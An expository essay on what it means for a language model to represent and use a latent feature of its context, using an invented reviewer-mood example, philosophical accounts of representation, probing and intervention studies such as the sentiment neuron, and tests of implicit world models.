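# Representation versus generation: what it means for a model to condition on a latent feature of its context

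## What it means to condition on something the context does not state

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. An image generator takes random noise, usually with a written prompt, and turns it into a picture. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with constants that training adjusts to fit a great many examples. Their output often fits something that the input does not state. Given three sulky sentences of a product review, a language model tends to write a fourth in the same tone. A generated street recedes correctly into the distance, although neither the prompt nor the noise contains depth measurements.

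A model's context is the input it has received when it produces its next output. A latent feature is a property of the context, or of whatever produced it, that the context does not state and that must be inferred, such as a reviewer's mood or the depth of a street. Researchers often say that a model "represents" such a feature and "uses" it. It is less obvious than it sounds what this adds to the observation that the output fits the feature, but a small invented example makes it easier to see.

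### A reviewer's mood

Suppose a reviewer is in a good mood or a bad one, with equal probability, and never mentions it. The review is a string of words, each either positive ("lovely") or negative ("flimsy"). The reviewer picks a positive word with probability 0.8 in a good mood and 0.2 in a bad mood. Given the mood, the picks are independent. A reader sees the words one at a time and tries to predict the next.

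Say the first word is positive. The probability of a good mood and a positive first word is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of a bad mood and a positive first word is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of a good mood is now 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. This is the posterior, the probability of a value of the latent feature given the context. The next word is positive with probability 0.8 if the mood is good and 0.2 if it is bad, so the forecast probability of a positive next word is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

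| Clue words so far | Posterior for a good mood | Probability that the next word is positive |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| one positive | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| two positive | 16/17, about 0.94 | 13/17, about 0.76 |
| one positive, one negative | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| three positive | 64/65, about 0.98 | about 0.79 |

Each positive word multiplies the odds of a good mood by four and each negative word divides them by four, so one of each cancels out. As positive words accumulate, the forecast approaches 0.8 but never exceeds it, because even a reviewer in a good mood uses a negative word one time in five.

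Written generally, with x for the context, y for the next output and z for a value of the latent feature, the calculation is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

The term p(z | x) is the posterior. The term p(y | x, z) is the forecast of someone who knew both the context and the feature. In the invented reviews, this forecast depends only on the mood, but in real text it also depends on the words already written, at least because the continuation must fit them grammatically. The sum weights the forecast for each value of z by that value's posterior probability. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution.

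*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies this formula to prompts. Its example prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. The latent feature here is the kind of document, one that matches names with nationalities. Each further example shifts the posterior towards it, much as each positive word shifts the odds on a good mood. But the proof assumes a model that has fitted its training distribution exactly, so it describes the forecasts of an ideal predictor, not the steps by which a network produces them.

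The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any z. If z is the weekday on which the reviewer was born, the sum is still correct, with seven equal forecasts each weighted by one seventh. Good forecasts are therefore not evidence that a model has worked out the weekday. The data can also be described without a latent feature. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) considers a text set in a bar, where a predictor that looked only at the last few words would lose the setting. A statistician can say that the word "bar" continues to affect the probabilities of words much later in the document, or that each document has a hidden context that affects the probabilities of all its words. The paper adopts the hidden context as a modelling choice.

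Sometimes summing over hidden causes reduces to counting. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) derives the formula for sequences in which a hidden grid of probabilities governs which symbol follows which. Averaging over every possible grid amounts to counting how often each symbol has followed the current one, then moving the proportions slightly towards equality. Counting is also enough for the invented reviews, where the number of positive words minus the number of negative words fixes the posterior exactly. A program that kept only this tally could make the best possible forecasts, and one could fairly describe it as either counting words or tracking a mood.

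### The same forecasts from a table

The calculator stores a single number, the posterior probability of a good mood. It updates this number after every clue word and computes its forecast from it. A second program is a lookup table that lists the calculator's forecast for every string of up to ten clue words (2,047 strings, including the empty one). It returns the forecast listed for the string that matches the context. For reviews with ten or fewer clue words, the two programs give identical forecasts, so nobody could tell them apart from the forecasts alone.

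People who say that a model "knows" the mood may be making any of three claims:

- the output claim: the output varies with the feature;
- the information claim: an internal state carries information about the feature;
- the use claim: the output varies with the feature because of that state.

The output claim holds for both programs. After one clue word, each program gives a positive next word an average probability of about 0.61 when the reviewer's mood is good and about 0.39 when it is bad, although neither has access to the mood.

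The information claim plainly holds for the calculator, whose stored number is the posterior. The table is a less clear case. Anyone who knows that it has selected the row for two positive words can work out that the posterior is 16/17, so the row carries information about the mood, but only in the weak sense that the two words themselves do. The claim tells us something more only if the internal state makes the mood easier to read than the input did. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) therefore ask whether an equally simple function of the raw input would have done as well.

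A third program adds the calculator to the lookup table. It stores the exact posterior but still takes every forecast from the table, so the information claim is true of it and the use claim is false. Li and colleagues describe the same possibility in a network, where one part of the internal state contains the feature and the later computation reads only the other part. Watching the program run will not reveal this, but changing the stored posterior will. After one positive word, the original calculator holds 0.8, and overwriting that with 0.2 drops its forecast from 0.68 to 0.32. The same change in the third program leaves the forecast at 0.68.

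*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes claims of the second and third kind about real language models: that they sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the context, and that these representations causally affect the text the models produce.

### From text to activations, and from noise to a picture

Testing such claims on a real network requires some idea of what its internal states are. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, each layer working on the output of the one before. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layers also move information between positions, so a word at the start of a review can affect the prediction at the end. The numbers computed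 at an intermediate layer for a given input are called activations. A last step converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. For "The Earth revolves around the", an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), a good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones.

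To write a text, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. The model's own words become evidence about the supposed author. As Andreas points out, a language model does not begin with a commitment to any set of beliefs; each sampled token narrows down what sort of writer the text could have. If the calculator writes a review from nothing, the first word is equally likely to be positive or negative. The second word has the same sentiment as the first 68% of the time, and the review gradually settles into one mood, even though no writer ever had that mood.

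During training, a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, receives pictures with varying amounts of random noise added and learns to estimate that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats this until a picture remains. Many systems do this on a compressed encoding of the picture instead of the pixels, and take a text prompt, converted into lists of numbers, as a further input at every step. The context at each step is therefore the partly cleaned image together with the prompt, and the network computes activations for it layer by layer, as a language model does for text. Depth is latent here, as mood is in a review, because a finished picture contains colours from which a viewer has to infer distances.

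Researchers investigate the information claim with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions they train to predict a feature from these activations, as one might read the mood from the calculator's stored number. They investigate the use claim with interventions, in which they deliberately change the activations while the network is running to see how the output changes.

The invented reviewer has a real counterpart from before the transformer era. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The network received no star ratings or other labels, yet one of its 4,096 internal units followed the sentiment of the text. A single threshold on that unit's value sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy,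 while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote, the reviews mostly matched that sentiment, though some of the negative ones still contained a pleased sentence.

The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conventional classifier that used runs of up to three words, with no language model, reached 91.87% on the same film reviews. The classifier needed labelled examples to learn which phrases matter, but its score shows that much of a review's sentiment can be detected from short phrases. Phrase counts cannot account for the effect of fixing the unit, which is the part of the result that bears on the claim that the model uses sentiment. That effect is still only partial because, as Li and colleagues note, sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

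Andreas built a case even closer to the invented one. He simulated an encyclopedia whose articles come from three types of author: one type believes one set of propositions, another believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both. He trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles. A linear probe on its state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for the first type of author, it wrote propositions of that type 89% of the time. This is good evidence for all three claims, but only in a simulated setting with three types of author.

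### Why the difference matters

The calculator and the table work equally well on familiar contexts. If an eleventh clue word is added, the table has no row for the string, but the calculator can still produce a forecast. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the similar example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. Actual networks return something for every input, so this kind of failure would show up as a poor forecast rather than a blank. The calculator can fail too. If a sarcastic reviewer wrote "lovely" and meant the opposite, it would estimate the mood incorrectly. But a wrong estimate pushes every later forecast the same way, so somebody who knows about the stored number can predict the errors.

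The difference also determines whether an engineer can monitor or alter the system from inside. With the calculator, the engineer can watch one number for warning of an angry review, and change that number to prevent it. The table has no such number. To make it behave as though the reviewer were cheerful, the engineer would have to rewrite up to 2,047 rows, and would learn nothing about the next table by doing so. The bolted-on calculator is worse, because its number is accurate but changing it has no effect on the review.

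### Imitation or a model of the source

Researchers throughout the literature hold two opposed expectations about real networks. One is that language models imitate the surface statistics of text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its best-known name and described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" forms of language from its training data. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in her lecture slides that people who talk to each other build up a shared model of the world, whereas a language model trains on linguistic form alone and has no access to meaning. She adds that some of the models' celebrated test scores came from accidental patterns in the test sets. The amount of information in surface statistics also supports this view. Li and colleagues, who do not share it, point out that just counting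 which words occur near each other gives a rough map of things such as gender and which capital belongs to which country.

The other expectation is that a network trained to predict text well ends up modelling what produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, argued for this in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that compressing the statistics of human writing requires understanding what in the world creates them, and that since people act on thoughts and feelings, a good enough predictor could deduce those as well. In the invented reviews, a forecaster who ignores the clue words is right half the time, and one who uses a single clue is right 68% of the time, so training that rewards good forecasts rewards anything that tracks the mood. But it rewards the lookup table just as much. Sutskever's argument therefore needs the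 further premise that for real language, with its endless supply of new sentences, inferring the cause is the only practical way to predict well. Checking that premise requires looking inside the networks.

The disagreement is partly about wording. Yetman observes that the sentence about stitching has two readings. It may describe only the task of combining words according to their distribution in a body of text, which nobody need dispute. Or it may describe the method as a kind of random draw from stored patterns, which conflicts with the claim that networks infer and use latent features. Li and colleagues think many networks may combine an internal model with miscellaneous rules of thumb. Such a network might track the reviewer's mood and also have learned by rote that "recommended" tends to follow "highly".

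## When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers commonly call any activation inside a network a representation. In that sense, a network represents a reviewer's mood if any of its activations vary with that mood, so the claim is hardly worth testing. If every causal step between input and output is a representation, calling something a representation explains nothing. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained in 2017 that the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he called "an utterly vacuous outlook".

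Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the loose sense of "representation" lets people study the mathematical properties of activations without first agreeing on which ones count as representations. The paper, written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing senses into three levels. At the level of information, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the level of usability, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a form that lets the system extract it. At the level of use, the state must affect what the system does. The paper does not rank the levels, because they suit different kinds of research. Saying that a model writes an angry sentence because it represents anger is a claim about use, since it says the state affects the output.

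### Information

The usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another is mutual information:

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

Z is the latent feature and R is the internal state. H(Z), the entropy of the feature, is the average surprise at learning its value. H(Z | R) is the average surprise that remains after learning R. If Z and R are independent, H(Z) and H(Z | R) are equal, so the mutual information, H(Z) − H(Z | R), is zero.

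In the invented reviews, good and bad moods are equally likely, so the mood has an entropy of 1 bit. One clue word moves the posterior probability of a good mood to 0.8 or 0.2. This leaves about 0.72 bits of entropy, so the word carries about 0.28 bits of information about the mood. Two clue words agree 68% of the time, leaving about 0.32 bits, and otherwise disagree, leaving the full bit. The remaining entropy averages about 0.54 bits, so two words carry about 0.46 bits. The calculator's stored number carries exactly as much information about the mood as the words do.

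A state that a network computes from a text can preserve the text's information about the mood or lose some of it, but cannot add any. The network can change the form of that information, however, which is why Baker and colleagues separate usability from information. In their example, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract the object's identity until later stages of the visual system have rearranged the signals.

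Carrying information is a very weak requirement for representation. Information is symmetric, so if an internal state carries information about the mood, the mood carries just as much information about the state. Information is also everywhere. A heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Nor is information enough to determine what a state represents. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. The activity of such a cell correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, so if carrying information were enough, the cell would represent all three.

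### From information to use

Yetman therefore adds three conditions. A state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets all four:

- information: R carries information about z;
- exploitability: the system's behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that fits the information R carries;
- behaviour: exploiting that information enables the system to behave robustly towards z;
- role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

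He illustrates them with a map of Toronto. A traveller who can navigate by the map can exploit its information about the streets, but someone who can only use it to mop up spilled milk cannot. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because that information plays no part in the traveller's behaviour.

A behaviour is robust, in Yetman's sense, if it withstands small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. The lookup table falls short only on this condition, because its success ends at the eleventh clue word. The row it selects carries information about the mood and also causes the forecast, since redirecting the program from the row for two positive words to the row for two negative ones lowers the probability of a positive next word from 13/17 to 4/17. A longer table would fail later, so robustness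 is a matter of degree, and the definition does not specify how much is enough. Yetman also claims only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, so a state that fails one of them might still be a representation.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for testing whether a model's activations represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding calls these criteria building blocks for a theory, not strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

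Harding proposes testing the information criterion by training a probe. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, its error sets a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the property. She proposes testing the use criterion with an intervention that removes this information from the activations, leaves everything else in them unchanged, and makes the output worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes these to 50% each, that is good evidence of use. If the model instead switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the output may be worse, but the more probable verb is still singular.

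Experimenters can only approximate this test. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information, so Harding requires that every plausible probe become less certain about the property. It is also impossible to check every other property. She offers the test as an ideal, and the closer an experiment comes to it, the more its result supports a claim about representation.

Yetman objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it also explains the owner's other trips across the city. If a network represents mood in Yetman's sense, the same state should matter both for predicting the next word and for predicting the star rating. Harding makes a narrower claim, about one task at a time. Specifying the task gives her a measure of better and worse outputs and lets her set aside whether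 a model's states have any meaning apart from human interpretation. Her claim is easier to establish, but Yetman's supports more predictions about what the network will do next.

Both accounts draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who explains representations as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to serve some task or function. Other philosophers add requirements that Harding and Yetman do not. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey theories that require a representation to mirror the structure of what it represents, or to have emerged from a process of selection, such as evolution. They argue that language models meet both requirements, with training as the selection process.

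### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, whose account Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and some background conditions, it is certain to be so. A state therefore cannot carry false information, which makes it hard to explain how a representation, such as a map, could be wrong if representing were only a matter of carrying information. Dretske allowed for error by tying what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of a learning period.

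Mutual information doesn't require certainty, but it still can't distinguish a correct representation from a mistaken one. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's internal state depends on the object's position as closely as it would without the glasses, so the amount of information doesn't reveal the mistake. They also mention people who see faces in electrical sockets. If a brain area responded identically to faces and to such sockets, its response would be a perfectly reliable sign that the object was one or the other. Responding to a socket is an error only if we assume that the area's task is to find people.

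Harding includes the possibility of misrepresentation because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them. Harding's test is to change the activations so that they indicate a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

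Yetman replies that a representation does not determine success or failure by itself, because the outcome also depends on the rule by which the system uses it. A traveller who aligns the map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably go wrong, even with an accurate map. A driver who stays on the highways will do perfectly well with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. He concludes that the criteria for representation need not include the possibility of misrepresentation.

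The argument is a stronger objection to a strict pairing of accuracy with success than to Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. She treats misrepresentation as one source of failure among others. The two accounts do disagree, however, about a variant of the calculator that stores the correct posterior but subtracts it from one before forecasting. After one positive word it stores 0.8, then gives a positive next word a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.68. On Yetman's account the stored number is a representation that enables robust failure, like the map held the wrong way round. It fails Harding's use test, because replacing it with an uninformative 0.5 moves the forecast to 0.5, which is closer to the correct 0.68. Since removing the information improves the output, the program does not count as using it to perform the forecasting task. Baker and colleagues'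 term for cases in which a system has good information but applies it badly, "misuse", is more natural here.

A wrong guess about an author is not enough to show that a network has misrepresented anything, because the network's internal state may represent a probability. Of the reviewers in a bad mood, one in five will open with a positive word, and the calculator will then store 0.8 for a good mood without making any arithmetical mistake. If that number represents the mood, it is misleading, and correcting it to 0 would improve the forecasts for this reviewer, but if it represents the probability of a good mood given the words so far, it is exactly right. Harding's definitions allow either reading because they compare the activations with a "true" distribution over the values of the property, and the experimenter has to decide what that distribution is.

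### A world model in four parts

Li and colleagues define what it means for a network to contain a "world model". Despite the name, the definition concerns only the current state of the world, not the ability to simulate what happens next. It applies to a single feature such as mood.

The world, W, includes whatever produced the data. An observation function, α, turns W into the data X that the network receives. Nobody has to be able to write α down, and for handwritten digits it covers people, pens and cameras. The network maps X to an output Y. Cutting it at an intermediate layer gives two functions, f₁, which computes the activations Z from X, and f₂, which computes Y from Z.

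Next comes M, a simplified description of the world, such as which digit somebody was trying to write. A function φ assigns the right description to each state w of the world. The activations contain M if some function g can recover it from them:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

One route from the world to the description goes through the data and the activations, and the other is direct. The definition holds if both routes give the same description, at least to a good approximation.

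Both g and φ must be simple. Without this restriction, a researcher could pick any function of the activations and claim that its output describes the world. A very complicated g might also do the inference itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Researchers often require g to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the activations. In harder cases, φ may just be a human labeller's judgement.

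| Part of the definition | Invented reviewer | Network trained on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| World, W | the reviewer, mood included | the writers of the reviews and their emotions |
| Data, X | clue words | review text |
| Activations, Z | the calculator's stored number | the values of the network's units |
| Output, Y | forecast for the next clue word | forecast for the next character |
| Description, M | good or bad mood | the writer's sentiment |
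| Simple function, g | check whether the number is above 0.5 | read the value of one unit |

Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no comparably simple function of the data X recovers M equally well. It is "emergent" if no comparably simple function of the output Y does. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on M, and causally complete if M determines the whole output.

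The first of these conditions is stricter than it may seem. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens about systems that evolve smoothly over time. If n numbers describe such a system's full state and an observer records only one number at each moment, 2n + 1 successive readings are generally enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of that state. A researcher who finds the hidden state in a network's activations may therefore have found only a record of the last few inputs.

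### The conditions applied to the reviewer

Nobody could recover the mood perfectly from the words, so the equation holds only approximately. The best guess is right 80% of the time after one clue word and about 90% after three. But the calculator stores as good an estimate as the words allow. Its model of the mood is also causal, since the forecast is above 0.5 exactly when the stored number indicates a good mood. It is not causally complete, because stored values of 0.8 and 16/17 both indicate a good mood but give different forecasts.

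By the other two conditions its model is trivial. The logarithm of the odds on a good mood is

log-odds = (number of positive words − number of negative words) × ln 4

This is a weighted sum of the two word counts, so anyone who has the counts can decode the mood without the calculator. The model is not "learned". On the output side, if p is the posterior for a good mood,

probability of a positive next word = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

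Subtracting 0.2 from the forecast and dividing the result by 0.6 recovers the posterior, so the model is not "emergent" either. The same calculation works for the forecasts in the lookup table.

The calculator was built to represent the mood, so it would be odd to conclude that it does not. The two conditions are better suited to judging a probe's success. In the invented reviews, a probe that decodes the mood adds nothing to what the word counts and the forecasts already show.

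A small change to the example removes both shortcuts. Suppose a reviewer starts with a positive or negative word at random. A reviewer in a good mood then repeats the previous word's sentiment 80% of the time, and one in a bad mood switches 80% of the time. The mood now shows in whether neighbouring words agree, and no weighted sum of two words, each coded as positive or negative, can separate agreement from disagreement. The mood can't be inferred from the forecast either. The posterior for a good mood is 0.8 after "lovely, lovely" and 0.2 after "lovely, flimsy", yet in both cases the next word is positive with probability 0.68. If a linear probe found the mood in a network trained on these reviews, the network would have had to combine the words in a way the probe could not.

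### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues use a network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews as their worked example. One of its units is now generally known as the sentiment neuron. Its values at the end of film reviews formed two well-separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Its value also rose and fell during a review, and Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of the local sentiment. They suggest that the network developed this unit because sentiment strongly predicts how a review continues.

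When they held the unit at one extreme while the network generated text, the text's sentiment mostly matched that setting. Some of the negative samples contain positive sentences, which they suggest may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They print only a handful of samples for each setting and don't report how often the text matched. The samples still support the "causal" condition, but not causal completeness.

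Whether the neuron is "learned" depends on what it is compared with, and the definition leaves that choice to the researcher. Since g here reads a single unit, a strict parallel would read a single character of the text. A single character reveals almost nothing about sentiment, so the neuron passes easily. It passes only narrowly against counts of short phrases, which did nearly as well on film reviews.

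Radford and colleagues also drew a conclusion about where the information lies. Because all 4,096 units classified reviews only slightly better than the one, they inferred that this single number held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the inference by training classifiers with and without the neuron. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

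| Units available to the classifier | Single sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| all units | 91.76 | 92.28 |
| all except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 91.77 |
| the sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron made almost no difference. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the single sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better than the neuron alone. Much of the neuron's information about sentiment was therefore also available in other units. The original comparison could not have revealed this, because one unit will seem to hold nearly all the information if the others repeat it.

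These results do not overturn the experiment on generated text, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs and did not alter the network while it generated text. Li and colleagues call the results unclear and say they do not affect the main point. But the results matter a good deal for Harding's use test. The test requires removing the information from the activations, and blanking the sentiment neuron would leave most of it in place. Fixing the neuron's value shows that it can push the text towards a sentiment, but not that the network depends on it. Later models show a similar influence, though researchers usually find it in a weighted combination of units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one such combination captures most of the sentiment in a range of language models, and that interventions on it change their output.

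A further experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest casts doubt on what the network was tracking. They added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test text and classified it from the network's final state, which includes the neuron. On the single sentences, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". On the full reviews, one extra word hardly affected accuracy, but ten brought it close to 50%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text was much less affected by the added words.

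The calculator, by contrast, gives every word equal weight, so after three positive words, one negative word lowers its posterior for a good mood only from 0.98 to 0.94. The network's final state seems to give far more weight to the latest words. The tone of the most recent text fits these results better than "sentiment of writer", which Li and colleagues list as the thing modelled, and that tone may well be the more useful guide to the next character. Readers can accept that the neuron influences the network's output and still disagree about whether it represents anything about the writer.

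## What outputs alone can show

No test of forecasts on short reviews can distinguish the lookup table from the calculator. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block based a general argument on a much larger table. In his thought experiment, programmers take all the conversations that a judge and a machine could type in an hour and store those in which the machine sounds like a sensible person. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and returns its next line.

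This machine would pass for a person without working anything out. Block uses it to defend the doctrine he calls psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is intelligent, so no amount of behavioural testing could tell them apart. The argument shows that some ways of producing sensible conversation are not intelligent, but it leaves open whether more than one way is.

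### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too large. Even with only two kinds of clue word, a table for reviews of up to n words needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 rows. For 300 words that is about 4 × 10⁹⁰ rows, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rows would outnumber those atoms within twenty tokens. Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable, so these figures do not affect his conclusion. But they do rule out a complete table as the explanation of how a real network handles new text.

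An incomplete table could still handle many new inputs if it retrieved approximate matches. Yetman discusses the suggestion that language models do this, and illustrates it with a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. The program has stored "kitten" with *chaton* but has not stored "kitty". Because "kitty" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", the program returns *chaton* for it too. Yetman replies that this is not an alternative to representation, since the program compares the input with stored representations of its features. Yetman is right, but the features in this case are letter pairs. Similarly, a program that matched new reviews to old ones by shared phrases would represent phrases, and would handle many new reviews well without any state that represented the reviewer's mood.

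### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue in more detail for Bender's view that training on form alone gives no access to meaning. They take meaning to be a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate, and text contains only the form. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

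Chatbots now answer such questions readily, so the story no longer holds as a prediction about outputs, but the argument about meaning does not depend on that prediction. A more serious reply is that form may carry much of the structure of the world. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the codes and names were paired at random. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code the wrong name but preserved the distances and directions between colours. Accuracy was 36%. The model is unlikely to have read the rotated pairs anywhere, so it had probably learned from text how colours relate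 to each other and used the sixty examples to map those relations onto the new codes.

It still got about two thirds of the answers wrong, although the scoring was strict ("wine" did not count for "dark red"). Bender and Koller could also accept the result and maintain that relations among words are not yet meaning. Conditioning on a latent feature requires much less than grasping meaning. A network could infer a reviewer's mood as the hidden cause of certain words, and use it in its predictions, without knowing what "mood" means in their sense.

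### Choosing contexts that separate the mechanisms

Better-designed tests can exclude some mechanisms. Take again the reviewers whose mood shows only in how often they repeat the previous word's sentiment (80% of the time in a good mood, 20% in a bad one). Compare two contexts, writing + for a positive word and − for a negative one:

- + + + − − −
- + − + − + −

Both contexts contain three positive and three negative words. Their first words match in sentiment, and so do their last words. They differ only in how often neighbouring words have the same sentiment. A program that counts positive and negative words must give both the same forecast, but the correct probability of a positive next word is about 0.21 in the first context and 0.80 in the second. Such pairs are harder to write in natural language, because a change in a writer's mood usually changes the words too, and a model may be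 responding to those words alone.

Two contexts can give the same forecast for the next word but different forecasts for longer sequences. For these reviewers, "lovely, lovely" and "lovely, flimsy" suggest opposite moods but give the same next-word forecast. However, the probability that the next two words are both positive is 0.52 after "lovely, lovely" and 0.16 after "lovely, flimsy". A test of the next word alone would therefore miss a program that confused the two contexts.

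Testing a model on inputs far from its training data rules out simple recall, but only if the experimenter knows what the training data were. This is difficult to establish for models trained on much of the web, so researchers also use artificial rearrangements, such as the rotated colours, and small networks whose training data they control. One such network played legal Othello moves after training on games from which researchers had removed a quarter of the possible lines of play.

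### Different histories, same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of looking beyond the next word into a general test for any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, then by the Myhill-Nerode theorem from formal language theory, at least one continuation is legal after only one of them.

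Their small example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The board can be shrunk to two columns that hold three disks each. The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" both put one disk in each column, so every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The history "1, 1" leads to a different board, but either column is still a legal next move. Playing column 1 twice more is legal after "1, 2" but illegal after "1, 1", because the first of those moves fills the column.

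A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random is certain to make a legal move in 9 of the 15 unfinished positions on the small board. On a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, the share of positions with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, so the program looks almost perfect if the tester checks only whether its next move is legal. It also passes a test of whether it treats "1, 2" and "2, 1" alike, since it treats all histories alike, but it fails completely at telling different boards apart. Both tests are needed, because a table that stored a separate entry for each history could tell different boards apart but accept different continuations after "1, 2" and "2, 1".

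Vafa and colleagues applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of directions between 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. A model counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every step a probability above 1%. The same-state score below is the average for pairs of histories that lead to the same place with the same destination. The different-state score is the share of continuations truly distinguishing two states that the model also used to distinguish them. The last column gives the share of complete routes that remained valid when a random legal turn replaced the model's choice at 10% of steps.

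| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same-state score | Different-state score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. It had learned to follow good routes but little about what to do elsewhere. The random walks covered far more of the city from unusual directions, and the model trained on them coped with detours.

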